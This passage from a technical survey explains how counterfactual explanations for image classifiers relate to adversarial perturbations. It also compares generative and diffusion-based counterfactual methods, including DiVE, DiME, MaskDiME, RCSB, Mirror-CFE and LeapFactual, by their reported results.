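To see how a boundary can be tilted, suppose every input is a pair of numbers (u, v), and v is always 0 in real data. Inputs of the predicted class have u = −10 and inputs of the target class have u = 10. The gap g = u + 20v classifies all of them correctly, but so does g = u, and no amount of such data can show which is better.

With g = u + 20v, an input at (−10, 0) is 10 units from the boundary along the line that contains the data. But the nearest point on the boundary is only 0.5 units away, at about (−9.98, 0.50). Nearly all of the change is in v, which never varies in real inputs, so this counterfactual has hardly moved towards the target class.

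Photographs also occupy a thin part of the space of possible pictures, so there are many directions like v. Freiesleben argues that this makes misclassified counterfactuals likely. Real pictures of different classes are far apart, so the closest input that the network assigns to a different class will probably be unlike anything in the training data. The network has to extrapolate to such inputs, and its classifications of them are unreliable. This problem is less likely with tabular data that have only a few features, and distance functions that favor changing only one or two features tend to preserve the relationships among the others.

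Wachter and colleagues suggest, informally, that these pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. Freiesleben thinks that many are realistic pictures that happened not to be in the training data, and that the meaningless ones lie further away. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because using a generative model to confine the search to plausible pictures removes adversarial perturbations only if they are implausible.

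### What distinguishes the two

Wachter and colleagues give two reasons for treating a counterfactual as an explanation and an adversarial perturbation as a failure of the network, even if the same computation produces both. Standard attacks make tiny changes to many variables, whereas a readable counterfactual changes only a few. The images these attacks produce also don't come from a possible world.

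Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They cite an attack in which changing a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to make a network misclassify a picture as at least one other class. That change is sparse and visible but explains nothing. They also note that adversarial pictures can still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so it is odd to call them impossible.

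Browne and Swift think the difference between a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial perturbation lies in what the input numbers mean. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough knows what income is, and can judge whether the bank should have considered it. A counterfactual about the redness of one pixel has the same form but is useless. Browne and Swift would prefer counterfactuals about units inside the network. In their invented example, a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a unit that generally responds to hubcaps had had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. But many units have no such clear meaning. Researchers have found one, for example, that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

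This account explains why a one-pixel change is useless, but it also wrongly implies that changing many pixels can't be meaningful. A few thousand individually meaningless pixels can together show a beak, which a viewer recognises without the network's internal units. Freiesleben similarly objects that Goyal and colleagues produced meaningful counterfactuals for photographs without using higher-level concepts. Their method is not the best example, because it edits features inside the network, which is close to what Browne and Swift recommend.

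Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual doesn't have to be. He imagines a classifier that always gives the true label. For a picture of a 3, a search for a counterfactual might return a similar picture that really shows a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts must be different.

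A less important difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual is by his definition the closest input with a different class, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance. An attacker can accept a larger change than necessary, and may prefer one because it is more likely to fool other networks. But unnecessary changes make an explanation misleading. If a loan applicant's counterfactual changes her gender as well as her income, she will think her gender counted against her, even if the classifier ignored it.

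By these definitions, the 8 that a network classifies as a 3 is adversarial because its true label is still 8, and it is also a counterfactual if no closer input changes the class. For pictures, a practical test is to ask people what the changed picture shows. This test is harder to apply to loans. Browne and Swift observe that when an algorithm's output determines who gets credit, there is no independent truth for it to get wrong. In Freiesleben's example of an attack on a loan system, an applicant claims to have two more pets than she has, so the falsehood is in the form she filled in.

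Pawelczyk and colleagues leave the definitions aside and ask when the two kinds of method return the same answer. For a linear score with weights w, a target score s and squared Euclidean distance, their solution for Wachter's search simplifies to a change of

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

Here λ multiplies the distance, not the error in the output. With s = 0, DeepFool's step is the same expression without the λ. The two changes therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length, and they coincide as λ shrinks to zero. (The paper gives a nonzero λ for exact agreement, but this doesn't satisfy the formula. In the two-feature model it would be 1.25, and the search would stop at an output of −1.2 instead of 0.)

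For a fixed λ, the difference in length is proportional to s − f(x), so it grows as the input gets further from the boundary. The general bounds that Pawelczyk and colleagues prove also become looser for such inputs. They checked the bounds on income, bail and credit data, using linear approximations for the neural networks, and found no violations. They also measured how closely the methods agree on which features change most. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the rank correlation between Wachter's method and the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97.

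All the experiments used Euclidean distance, which makes the two kinds of method more likely to agree. With the weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the methods can change different features even when the score is linear. The results are good evidence that the methods do much the same thing when they measure distance in the same way. But because the data were tabular, the results don't show how often a counterfactual for a photograph is adversarial.

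### The case for adversarial perturbations as explanations

None of these accounts shows that an adversarial perturbation misrepresents the network. *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) even uses the smallest adversarial perturbation as the explanation. It trains a second network to output this perturbation for any input, and treats the features that change most as the most important. For a linear classifier, this ranking is the same as the gradient's. On a two-dimensional test dataset, the perturbation's direction was almost identical to that of LIME's explanation for the vast majority of points.

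A perturbation can also be invisible to people and still reflect evidence that the network is right to use. Suppose that each of a picture's 150,528 values is on average half a grey level above the overall mean in the target class and half a grey level below it in the predicted class. Suppose also that every value varies independently, with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels. Guessing the class from one value would be right 50.4% of the time. Guessing from the sum of all the values would be right more than 99.99% of the time, because the random variation largely cancels. A person would see no difference between the classes, but a classifier that uses the sum is excellent. Raising every value by one grey level turns a typical picture of the predicted class into what this classifier treats as a typical picture of the target class. As an account of the classifier, this counterfactual is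 exactly right. (Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so real cases will be less extreme.)

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim that something like this happens in ordinary datasets. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it still does so after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to the input. The sum of the pixel values is useful, but it stops being robust once the adversary can change each value by half a grey level. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over patterns that people can't see.

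To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features should predict the labels correctly. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. Take a training picture, for instance of a cat, and choose another class as the target.
2. Add a small adversarial perturbation, so that an ordinary network assigns the picture to the target class.
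3. Label the picture with the target class. To a person, it is a photograph of a cat with the wrong label.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified the ordinary test photographs with good accuracy, which would be surprising if the perturbations were meaningless noise. In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so the visible content was unrelated to the label. In another, they gave every class a fixed target, so all the cats might be labelled "deer". A network that relied on visible features would then learn to call cats deer and fail the test. The new network did much better than that, so it must have learned something about real deer from the perturbations.

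In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features. They altered a randomly chosen picture until its activations in the last hidden layer of a robust network matched those of a training picture, then gave it the training picture's label. An ordinary network trained on such pictures was more resistant to attack than one trained on the originals. When they matched an ordinary network's activations instead, the network trained on the resulting pictures was accurate but had almost no resistance.

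Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making explanations look sensible to people, for example by favouring smooth or simple changes, may hide features that the network uses. In their view, an explanation can be both readable and faithful only if the network is trained differently.

### Objections to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh pointed out a weakness in the version with random target classes. Small perturbations can carry traces of robust features, and the new network may learn from these if the visible content is unrelated to the label. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that this can happen but point to the version with fixed targets, where the robust features still indicate the original class and so should mislead the new network.

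Eric Wallace's comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions whether the perturbations are needed. He trained a network to about 63% accuracy, had it label 50,000 training pictures, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mislabelled, unperturbed pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set. Wallace argues that the errors reveal how the first network classifies, so the second learns to imitate it. The same may have happened in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

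This objection weakens the claim about the data more than the claim about explanations. If a second network can learn to imitate the first from its adversarial perturbations, the perturbations contain a good deal of information about how the first network classifies inputs. A faithful explanation should contain that information, whether or not the patterns are genuine features of deer.

Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial perturbations don't carry features of the data. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others, and when he repeated the experiment with them, the new network failed to learn. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that other causes might exist, and they cite his work. His perturbations resemble the change in v in the toy example, which exploits a weight that real data never tested.

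Later work has also disputed what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone, not just train as a classifier with labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small patterns that accompany meaningful ones. If so, a perturbation could look like noise even though the feature behind it normally responds to something a person would recognise.

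The most relevant recent evidence on counterfactuals comes from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026). They replicated the original experiments, then tried to distinguish features from "adversarial bugs", their term for perturbations that exploit a quirk of one network. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They divided this change by the usual difference in average output between unperturbed pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, and a result near 0 means only the attacked network does.

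Bugs were common among the weakest attacks on CIFAR-10, but once the permitted change passed a certain size, most successful attacks altered features that the other networks also used. Finding the nearest counterfactual means finding the smallest change that works, so the search is especially likely to return a bug. Enforcing proximity more strictly may therefore make the result less informative about how the two classes differ.

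Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial pictures kept the target class. Only 3.9% of the pictures constructed to fool a single network did, and 85.7% returned to their original class. A bug is still a true fact about the network, but it may not hold for a photo taken from a slightly different position. The method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features, so it would misclassify a feature that only one network had learned as a bug. Crawford and colleagues add that real cases probably form a continuum between bugs and features.

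### Training networks so that the gradient is meaningful

If ordinary training causes the problem, adversarial training might remove it. In adversarial training, an adversary perturbs each picture within a fixed limit, and the network has to classify the result correctly. In the example with the half-grey-level differences, an adversary that can change each value by one grey level can more than cancel those differences, so a network that used their sum would make more errors. The network therefore has to rely on larger differences, which people are more likely to see.

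The gradient should then point in a more useful direction. Ilyas and colleagues show, in a theoretical example with two bell-shaped clusters of data, that an ordinary classifier's gradient can be much less aligned with the direction between the classes than a robust classifier's. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 resisted bugs, and that attacks mostly altered features of the data only when each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness scale. The nearest counterfactual for such a network should usually differ from the input in a way people can see.

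Training an ordinary network on images processed to remove non-robust features protects it from attacks much less than adversarial training does. When Crawford and colleagues tried it, accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the processed images still contained non-robust features.

Another approach limits how fast the output can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the Euclidean distance that the input moves. If the output is 5 and the boundary is at 0, the input must move at least 5 units to change class. The training objective must also push the boundary away from the inputs, because dividing any smooth enough network's output by a large constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without moving the boundary.

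Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study networks with two classes that minimise

E_B[f] − E_A[f] + λ E[max(0, m − y f)]

The first two terms are the average outputs for classes B and A, so training pushes the outputs of the two classes apart. The last term penalises pictures on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin m of it, where y is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Because the output can't change faster than the input, the outputs can differ by a lot only if they depend on directions in which the classes are far apart. Patterns of half a grey level therefore contribute much less than differences of shape or colour.

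This objective is closely related to optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Here it pairs pictures of class A with pictures of class B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for the best possible network, the gradient at a picture almost always points along the line to its partner in the other class. If the classes are completely separate and the margin is small enough, the nearest point on the boundary lies on the same line, at

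x − f(x)∇f(x)

At this point the nearest adversarial perturbation and the counterfactual are the same, and the gradient stays accurate up to the boundary. If the output is 5 and the boundary is 5 units away, the output has to fall by one unit for every unit of distance, because if it fell more slowly at first, it would later have to fall faster than the limit allows. Saturation and curvature therefore can't make the gradient misleading along this line, however far away the boundary is.

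The theorems apply to an ideal network that trained networks only approximate, but the examples are encouraging. In photographs of faces, following the gradient opened or closed a mouth. In pictures of cats and dogs, it mainly changed the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose. People can say what these changes show even though the individual pixels have no meaning of their own, which counts against the strict version of Browne and Swift's argument. Serrurier and colleagues went past the boundary to make these pictures, so the pictures are not the nearest counterfactuals. A picture exactly on the boundary may look like a mixture of the two classes.

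The counterfactuals were less clear for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Serrurier and colleagues suspect that defining a transport plan for every pair of classes is too difficult. The heat maps did improve on ImageNet. One test replaces sets of pixels with noise and measures the correlation between their total importance in the map and the drop in the class's score. For the plain gradient on ImageNet, this correlation was 0.240 with the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 with an ordinary one. For cats and dogs, the two networks hardly differed, with correlations of 0.091 and 0.080.

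The cost is lower accuracy and longer training:

| Network | Cats and dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 75% |
| 1-Lipschitz | 96% | 67% |
| 1-Lipschitz, twice the parameters | not given | 70% |

Training took three to six times as long, although classifying a picture took about the same time. The method also can't explain a network that is already in use. Replacing an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one gives clearer explanations of the new network, but doesn't show why the old one classified the bird as an auklet.

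## Keeping counterfactual images plausible

Most recent methods keep the existing classifier unchanged and search only among images that a generative model can produce. A generative model is a network trained on many real pictures to produce new ones like them. If it was trained only on faces, the search is much less likely to end in a face that looks the same as the original but contains invisible noise.

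Cao and colleagues write this idea as a variant of Wachter's objective. Let G be a generator that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into a picture G(z). If f is the classifier, y′ the target class and z₀ the latent vector of the query image, the search minimises

L(f(G(z)), y′) + λ d(G(z₀), G(z))

L is the penalty for missing the target class, and λ now sets the weight of the distance. The search adjusts z, not the pixels directly. By the chain rule, its gradient is the pixel gradient multiplied by the generator's derivatives. This multiplication removes every direction in which the generator can't move the image.

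In the earlier example with the gap u + 20v, the nearest counterfactual left the data by changing v. A generator that has learned the data outputs only pairs of the form (z, 0), so the search has to change u instead, and the result is a realistic input. But a classifier with the gap u, which ignores v, would get exactly the same counterfactual. The generator therefore removes both the adversarial perturbation and the evidence that the original classifier gives v a weight of 20.

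### Searching a generator's latent space

In a latent-space search, the classifier determines the direction of each step and whether the result is valid. The generator determines which pictures are available and which features change together. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a latent vector and a decoder turns the vector back into a picture. The training encourages each latent number to control a separate aspect of the picture, such as hair colour. Their method, DiVE, has three steps:

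1. Encode the query image as z.
2. Add several different changes ε₁, ε₂, … to z and decode each result into a picture.
3. Adjust all the changes together by gradient descent. The penalties apply when the classifier doesn't give the desired output, when a picture differs from the query image, when many latent numbers change, and when two of the changes resemble each other.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that searches of this kind tend to produce trivial counterfactuals. For example, they change a smile classifier's output to "smiling" by adding a smile. A developer learns more from a counterfactual that changes the output by altering the hair, because that reveals a bias. DiVE's best version therefore divides the latent numbers into groups and lets each counterfactual change only one group, so most of the counterfactuals can't change the numbers that most affect the classifier's output. It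 uses gradients to form the groups, by averaging products of the derivatives of the classifier's log-probability.

Rodríguez and colleagues counted the non-trivial counterfactuals using a second classifier built on a face-recognition network. A counterfactual counted as non-trivial if the original classifier gave it the desired label and the second did not. On CelebA, for a classifier of the attribute "young", 51% of the counterfactuals from DiVE's best version were non-trivial, compared with 44% without the groups and 5% for an earlier method called Progressive Exaggeration.

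By Freiesleben's definition, a picture that the classifier mislabels is an adversarial example, so this test rewards adversarial examples whose changes people can see. These are useful for finding the classifier's faults, but they answer "why not smiling?" poorly when the classifier has correctly labelled an unsmiling face, because the right answer is that the smile is missing. Some of the disagreements could also be the second classifier's mistakes, although Rodríguez and colleagues found that its labels correlated significantly with people's.

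DiVE's pictures were realistic by the standards of 2021. Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures as another network represents them. A lower score means the sets are more similar. For smiles, DiVE scored 29.4 and Progressive Exaggeration 35.8. In later comparisons on larger photographs of faces, DiVE scored 107.0, and a face-recognition check found the same person in only 35.7% of the pairs of original and counterfactual pictures. Much of the progress since then has come from better generators.

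### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier's gradients

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, it receives mixtures of a picture x and random noise ε,

zₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to predict ε. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time then produces a new picture. For a counterfactual, the process starts from the query image with a moderate amount of noise, which hides the details but leaves the layout visible. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the target class, and the diffusion model redraws it so that it looks real.

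*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2022 method called DiME, which had to account for ordinary classifiers being trained on clean pictures. Halfway through the process the picture is still noisy, so the gradient describes how the classifier responds to an input unlike those it was trained on. Even if that gradient is correct, it may have little to do with the features that distinguish the classes in clean photographs.

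DiME solves this by finishing the denoising at every step, running the classifier on the clean image and using the resulting gradient. It starts at step 60, so one attempt takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, consistent with the figure of around 1,800 given by Oueslati and colleagues. Their own method, C-VCE, avoids the problem by building a classifier into the diffusion model and training it to work with noisy images, but the counterfactuals then explain that classifier rather than one already in use.

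A faster option is to estimate the clean picture in one step, by solving the mixing formula for x with the predicted noise ε̂:

x̂ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

The estimate approximates an average over all the clean pictures that the noise could be hiding. If the noise hides whether a mouth is open, the average shows a blurred, half-open mouth, which is again unlike the classifier's training pictures. Errors in ε̂ can also become larger in x̂, by a factor of about 1.7 when aₜ is 0.25.

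Guo and colleagues measured the damage by changing DiME one step at a time on CelebA, with smiling as the attribute to change.

| Version | Valid counterfactuals | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiME, full denoising at every step | 97.2% | 3.17 |
| One-step estimate | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| One-step estimate, gradient 8 times as strong | 100% | 15.94 |
| The same with a fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| MaskDiME, with masks that adapt | 100% | 0.71 |

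Pushing the image harder toward the target class is enough to change the class even when the gradient is unreliable, but it spoils the image. MaskDiME limits this damage by using masks to restrict what can change. At each step, it ranks the pixels by the size of the classifier's derivative at the current clean estimate. It lets the top 5% change for smiles, or 10% for most other tasks, along with a small border, and restores the original image everywhere else. A second, smaller mask limits what changes in the clean estimate. MaskDiME is more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

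The FID of 0.71 overstates how realistic the counterfactuals are, because a picture that copies most of its pixels from a real photograph is bound to score well on this measure. Guo and colleagues also report a stricter version that compares counterfactuals made from half of the pictures with the originals in the other half. On that version, DiME scored 4.89 and MaskDiME 3.29, a much smaller improvement than the ordinary scores suggest.

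In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) think the changing noise level is itself a problem, since edits spread too widely when noise is high and can't change enough when it is low. FiRe keeps the noise level fixed, at a mix of 60% query image and 40% noise. A separate network trained for the purpose predicts a clean image in one step. The classifier's gradient passes back through that network to the noisy mixture, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times, stopping once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

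The noise level controls how much of the picture the generator can redraw. In tests on CelebA-HQ, a set of larger, sharper face photographs, 20% noise gave valid counterfactuals in 87.3% of cases, and 40% noise did so in 99.9%. Raising the noise to 80% did not improve validity further, but the FID rose from 1.98 to 12.6. Stopping FiRe once it reached the target probability also helped. When it continued past that point, the FID rose to 3.47 and more facial attributes changed.

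Zeng and colleagues discuss the division of labour most explicitly in a later paper, *CLEAR* (2026). At each step of their method, also called CLEAR, the generator supplies a direction v in latent space and the classifier's gradient supplies a push u. When u partly opposes v, CLEAR weakens the opposing component of u and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (−0.3, 0.95), CLEAR removes 60% of the opposing component, leaving (−0.12, 0.95). It removes that component entirely when the cosine of the angle between u and v is −0.5 or lower. This probably filters out a good deal of adversarial noise, but it could also filter out strange classifier behaviour that the user would have wanted to know about.

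The next table gives the results for smiles on CelebA-HQ with a DenseNet-121 classifier. Face similarity compares the features that a face-recognition network computes for the two pictures, with 1 as the maximum. The last column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed.

| Method | Valid | Face similarity | FID | Stricter FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 |
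| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 0.94 | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 |

One research group developed the last three methods and took DiME's figures from earlier work. Validity was already high in 2022, and most of the gain since then has come from changing less of the picture. All three methods use a gradient-based heat map to choose which area may change, so a misleading gradient can still put the edit in the wrong place. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for ImageNet, where gradients are noisier.

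### Restricting the edit to one region

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had turned into a bulbul. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. The classifier then output "bulbul", but nobody could tell from the picture which change was responsible.

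Their method, RCSB, fixes a region in advance and leaves every pixel outside it exactly as it was. It works as follows:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the query image, add up their absolute values within small square cells, and select the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the picture, such as 10%.
2. Partly replace the content of the region with noise.
3. Let a generator trained to fill gaps in pictures restore the region step by step, while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards the target class.

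The user can also draw the region by hand, or have a segmentation model outline an object. The classifier receives a mostly clean picture throughout, so its gradient is less misleading than in DiME. Sobieski and colleagues still had to take the gradient on a one-step estimate of the clean picture, smooth it over successive steps and rescale it before the filled-in regions looked right.

Guo and colleagues later compared RCSB with diffusion methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 classifier. The classes were paired, and the target for each image was the other class in its pair.

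| Pair of classes | DiME, valid | RCSB, valid | MaskDiME, valid | DiME, FID | RCSB, FID | MaskDiME, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel and zebra | 0% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 222.9 | 8.0 | 32.5 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 0% | 100% | 100% | 322.8 | 23.0 | 36.2 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 0% | 100% | 100% | 268.2 | 17.2 | 37.4 |

DiME failed completely here, which shows that good results on faces guarantee little elsewhere, although Sobieski and colleagues, who ran it, may not have found its best settings. The sorrel and zebra pair was the hardest for RCSB, MaskDiME and several other methods in the comparison. These two animals arguably look less alike than the two cats do, which fits the expectation that a distant target class is harder to reach, but three pairs are too few to establish that.

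Sobieski and colleagues say that limiting changes to one region of the image allows causal conclusions about the model's reasoning. If only the head has changed and the classifier now outputs "bulbul", the change to the head caused the new output. But this doesn't mean the head was the reason for the original decision. In one of their examples, the classifier relabels a cat as a tiger when either its paws or its snout is given a tiger's colouring.

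In another experiment, Sobieski and colleagues assigned each photograph a random irregular region covering 10% to 20% of the picture, without checking whether the classifier relied on it. RCSB still produced valid counterfactuals for 87.6% of the horses and zebras and for about 97% of the photographs in the other two pairs. They present this as evidence of versatility, but it also means that a successful edit is weak evidence that its region was special, because almost any region of that size would have worked. Many of the random regions will have overlapped the animal, and their average area was larger than the 10% used in the main test, so the heat map may be more helpful than these figures suggest.

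### Moving through the classifier's own features

Chowdhury and colleagues give the classifier more control. Their method, Mirror-CFE, works with the features h in the classifier's last hidden layer, where the boundary is flat (g = w·h + b) and no search is necessary. The shortest path towards the target class is a straight line:

h(k) = h − 2k · g · w / ‖w‖²

(The printed formula leaves out one division by ‖w‖.) Along this line the gap is (1 − 2k)g. A gap that starts at −5 reaches 0 at k = 0.5, +1 at k = 0.6 and +5 at k = 1. Chowdhury and colleagues compare the boundary to a mirror, since the point at k = 1 is as far behind it as h is in front. The direction w is the gradient of the gap with respect to the features, so in this space the gradient and the counterfactual agree completely, however far away the boundary is.

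The hard part is turning h(k) back into a picture, and Chowdhury and colleagues train a decoder to do it. The training rewards pictures that look real and that the classifier maps back to the intended features and probabilities. Their first version also rewarded similarity to the query image, which led the decoder to produce adversarial perturbations. They replaced that reward with one for preserving relative distances. If h(k) is halfway between the query and a real example of the target class in feature space, the picture should be about halfway between them in pixels too. Extra connections carry fine detail over from the query image, and a heat map limits where that detail may change.

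Moving k from 0 to 1 animates the whole transition. The animation shows which changes come early and which only make the classifier more confident, whereas a single counterfactual shows just one point beyond the decision boundary. For instance, when a 9 becomes a 4, the first image classified as a 4 has only a small part of a line erased.

To detect adversarial results, Chowdhury and colleagues blur each counterfactual slightly and classify it again, since blurring should destroy invisible patterns. On handwritten digits, with a ResNet-18 classifier, the first valid pictures from Mirror-CFE all reached the target class. After blurring, 99% were still classified as the target class, compared with 79% for C3LT, the strongest competitor. Mirror-CFE's pictures were about as close to the originals as C3LT's and had a better FID (3.25 against 8.95).

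However, the blur test misses some adversarial pictures. On photographs of clothing and blood cells, 99% of the first valid pictures survived blurring, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of those they show as adversarial, and visible changes appear only as k approaches 1. They also observe that some methods may score best for proximity and realism because their changes are adversarial, since an almost unchanged photograph is both close to the original and realistic.

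The comparisons also depend on how well researchers tune the competing methods. In this study, a latent-space search with a variational autoencoder gave valid counterfactuals for 2% of the digits, while Cao and colleagues got 83% from the same kind of search.

In Mirror-CFE, the classifier determines the path, and the decoder turns each point on it into a picture. The classifier discards much of the picture before its last layer, so many different pictures lead to the same features, and the decoder has some freedom in which one it draws. If the classifier ignores the colour of a bird's legs, the decoder could draw them in the original colour or the target's, and both pictures would match h(k) equally well.

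### Aiming past the learned boundary

Cao and colleagues' method, LeapFactual, uses the classifier only as a source of labels. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic data. Each training step takes a random noise vector z₀ and the latent vector z₁ of a real picture, chooses a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from that point. The network also receives the class that the classifier assigns to the picture, so it learns a separate flow for each class.

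Every class's flow starts from the same noise distribution. Following the flow backwards from a picture of an 8 therefore leads to a noise vector that no longer indicates the class but still reflects the handwriting style. Cao and colleagues call this step lifting, and they prove that, with ideal training, it removes exactly the class information. They then follow the target class's flow forwards, which they call landing, and decode the result.

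Suppose each picture has a single latent number, and the numbers for two classes have the same bell-shaped spread around averages of −2 and 2. For a picture at −1.5, lifting subtracts its class average, which gives 0.5, and landing adds the other class's average, which gives 2.5. The picture changes class but keeps its style, because it is still 0.5 above the average. But the result is the same whether the classifier's boundary is at −1 or 1, and a picture with the same style from any third class would also end up at 2.5.

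LeapFactual takes many small leaps so that the counterfactual depends on the original class and the boundary. Each leap removes a little of the current class and adds a little of the target class, and the classifier then labels the result. Once the label is the target class, removing and adding cancel out and the picture stops changing. An optional second stage then adds slightly more than it removes, which moves the picture further into the target class. Cao and colleagues call the results "reliable" counterfactuals. They argue that a picture just across the learned boundary may not have crossed the true one, so the classifier may label it a 6 even though it lacks the features of a 6.

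The extra stage raised the share of valid counterfactuals for handwritten digits from 98.7% to 99.1%, with a simple classifier that was 96.6% accurate. It also made the counterfactuals less similar to the originals, although Cao and colleagues say it did not. In their table, the average error in the digit's area, relative to the original, rose from 0.167 to 0.230, and all five other measures of shape got worse.

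In a more revealing experiment, they trained a weak classifier on 20% of a collection of galaxy photographs in ten classes. For every training photograph, they generated a counterfactual for each of the other nine classes and labelled it with the target class. They then added some of these counterfactuals to the training set and retrained the classifier.

| Training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% of the photographs | 81.1% |
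| With all the standard counterfactuals | 79.7% |
| With all the reliable counterfactuals | 82.4% |
| 100% of the photographs | 85.3% |

The standard counterfactuals lowered the accuracy, probably because many of them still show the original type of galaxy, so their new labels are wrong. They are poor training data, but they are what a faithful explanation of a weak classifier should look like, because they show that it changes its decision too early. The reliable counterfactuals correct this mistake, so the user can't see it. They also taught the new classifier something the weak one had not learned, which most likely came from the generator. The user may therefore learn more about galaxies than about the classifier from these images.

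LeapFactual moves an input towards typical examples of what the classifier labels as the target class, without access to the true class boundary. If the classifier is usually right, those examples are mostly real members of the class. But if it makes a systematic error, such as labelling every blurred galaxy as round, the flow will learn blur as part of being round.

A method that uses only labels needs no gradient from the classifier, so the classifier could even be a person. Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, in place of a human judge to decide whether faces were smiling. Five leaps changed the label of 70.6% of 1,024 faces. Twenty leaps changed 99.3% but altered the pictures more.

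### What the generator contributes

With all these methods, a good generator can make changes that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose that people in the training photographs narrow their eyes whenever they smile, and that the classifier uses only the mouth. A generator that has learned this pattern will change the eyes and the mouth together. The counterfactual is valid, close to the original and realistic, but the user wrongly concludes that the eyes matter. Classifying the picture again doesn't reveal the mistake, because the classifier does assign it to the target class.

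Rodríguez and colleagues provide some direct evidence of this. They trained one smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women didn't, and another on photographs without this bias. They then measured how often a counterfactual changed the apparent gender of the face, and compared the result with an estimate of how much each classifier confused smiling with gender.

| Classifier and target class | DiVE's counterfactuals that change gender | Estimated true value |
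|---|---|---|
| Biased, smiling | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, not smiling | 36% | 67% |
| Unbiased, smiling | 10% | 4% |
| Unbiased, not smiling | 7% | 0% |

DiVE correctly indicates which classifier is biased but greatly understates the bias. For the unbiased classifier, it changes gender more often than it should given the classifier's behaviour, as expected from the objection. A user who saw only a few pictures could draw the wrong conclusion about either classifier.

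Masks reduce the problem by leaving less of the picture for the generator to redraw. The number of changed attributes fell from 2.63 with DiME to 1.22 with FiRe, which suggests that masks work. Within the mask, however, the generator can still add white teeth to a smile that the classifier would have recognised without them. Fixed regions give a stronger guarantee, since nothing outside them can have contributed to the result. They also protect the rest of the picture from the generator's known weaknesses. Diffusion models often draw hands badly, for example, so when Sobieski and colleagues turned one kind of snake into another, they limited the change to the animal. But if the region covers the whole snake, its colour, pattern and shape can still change together.

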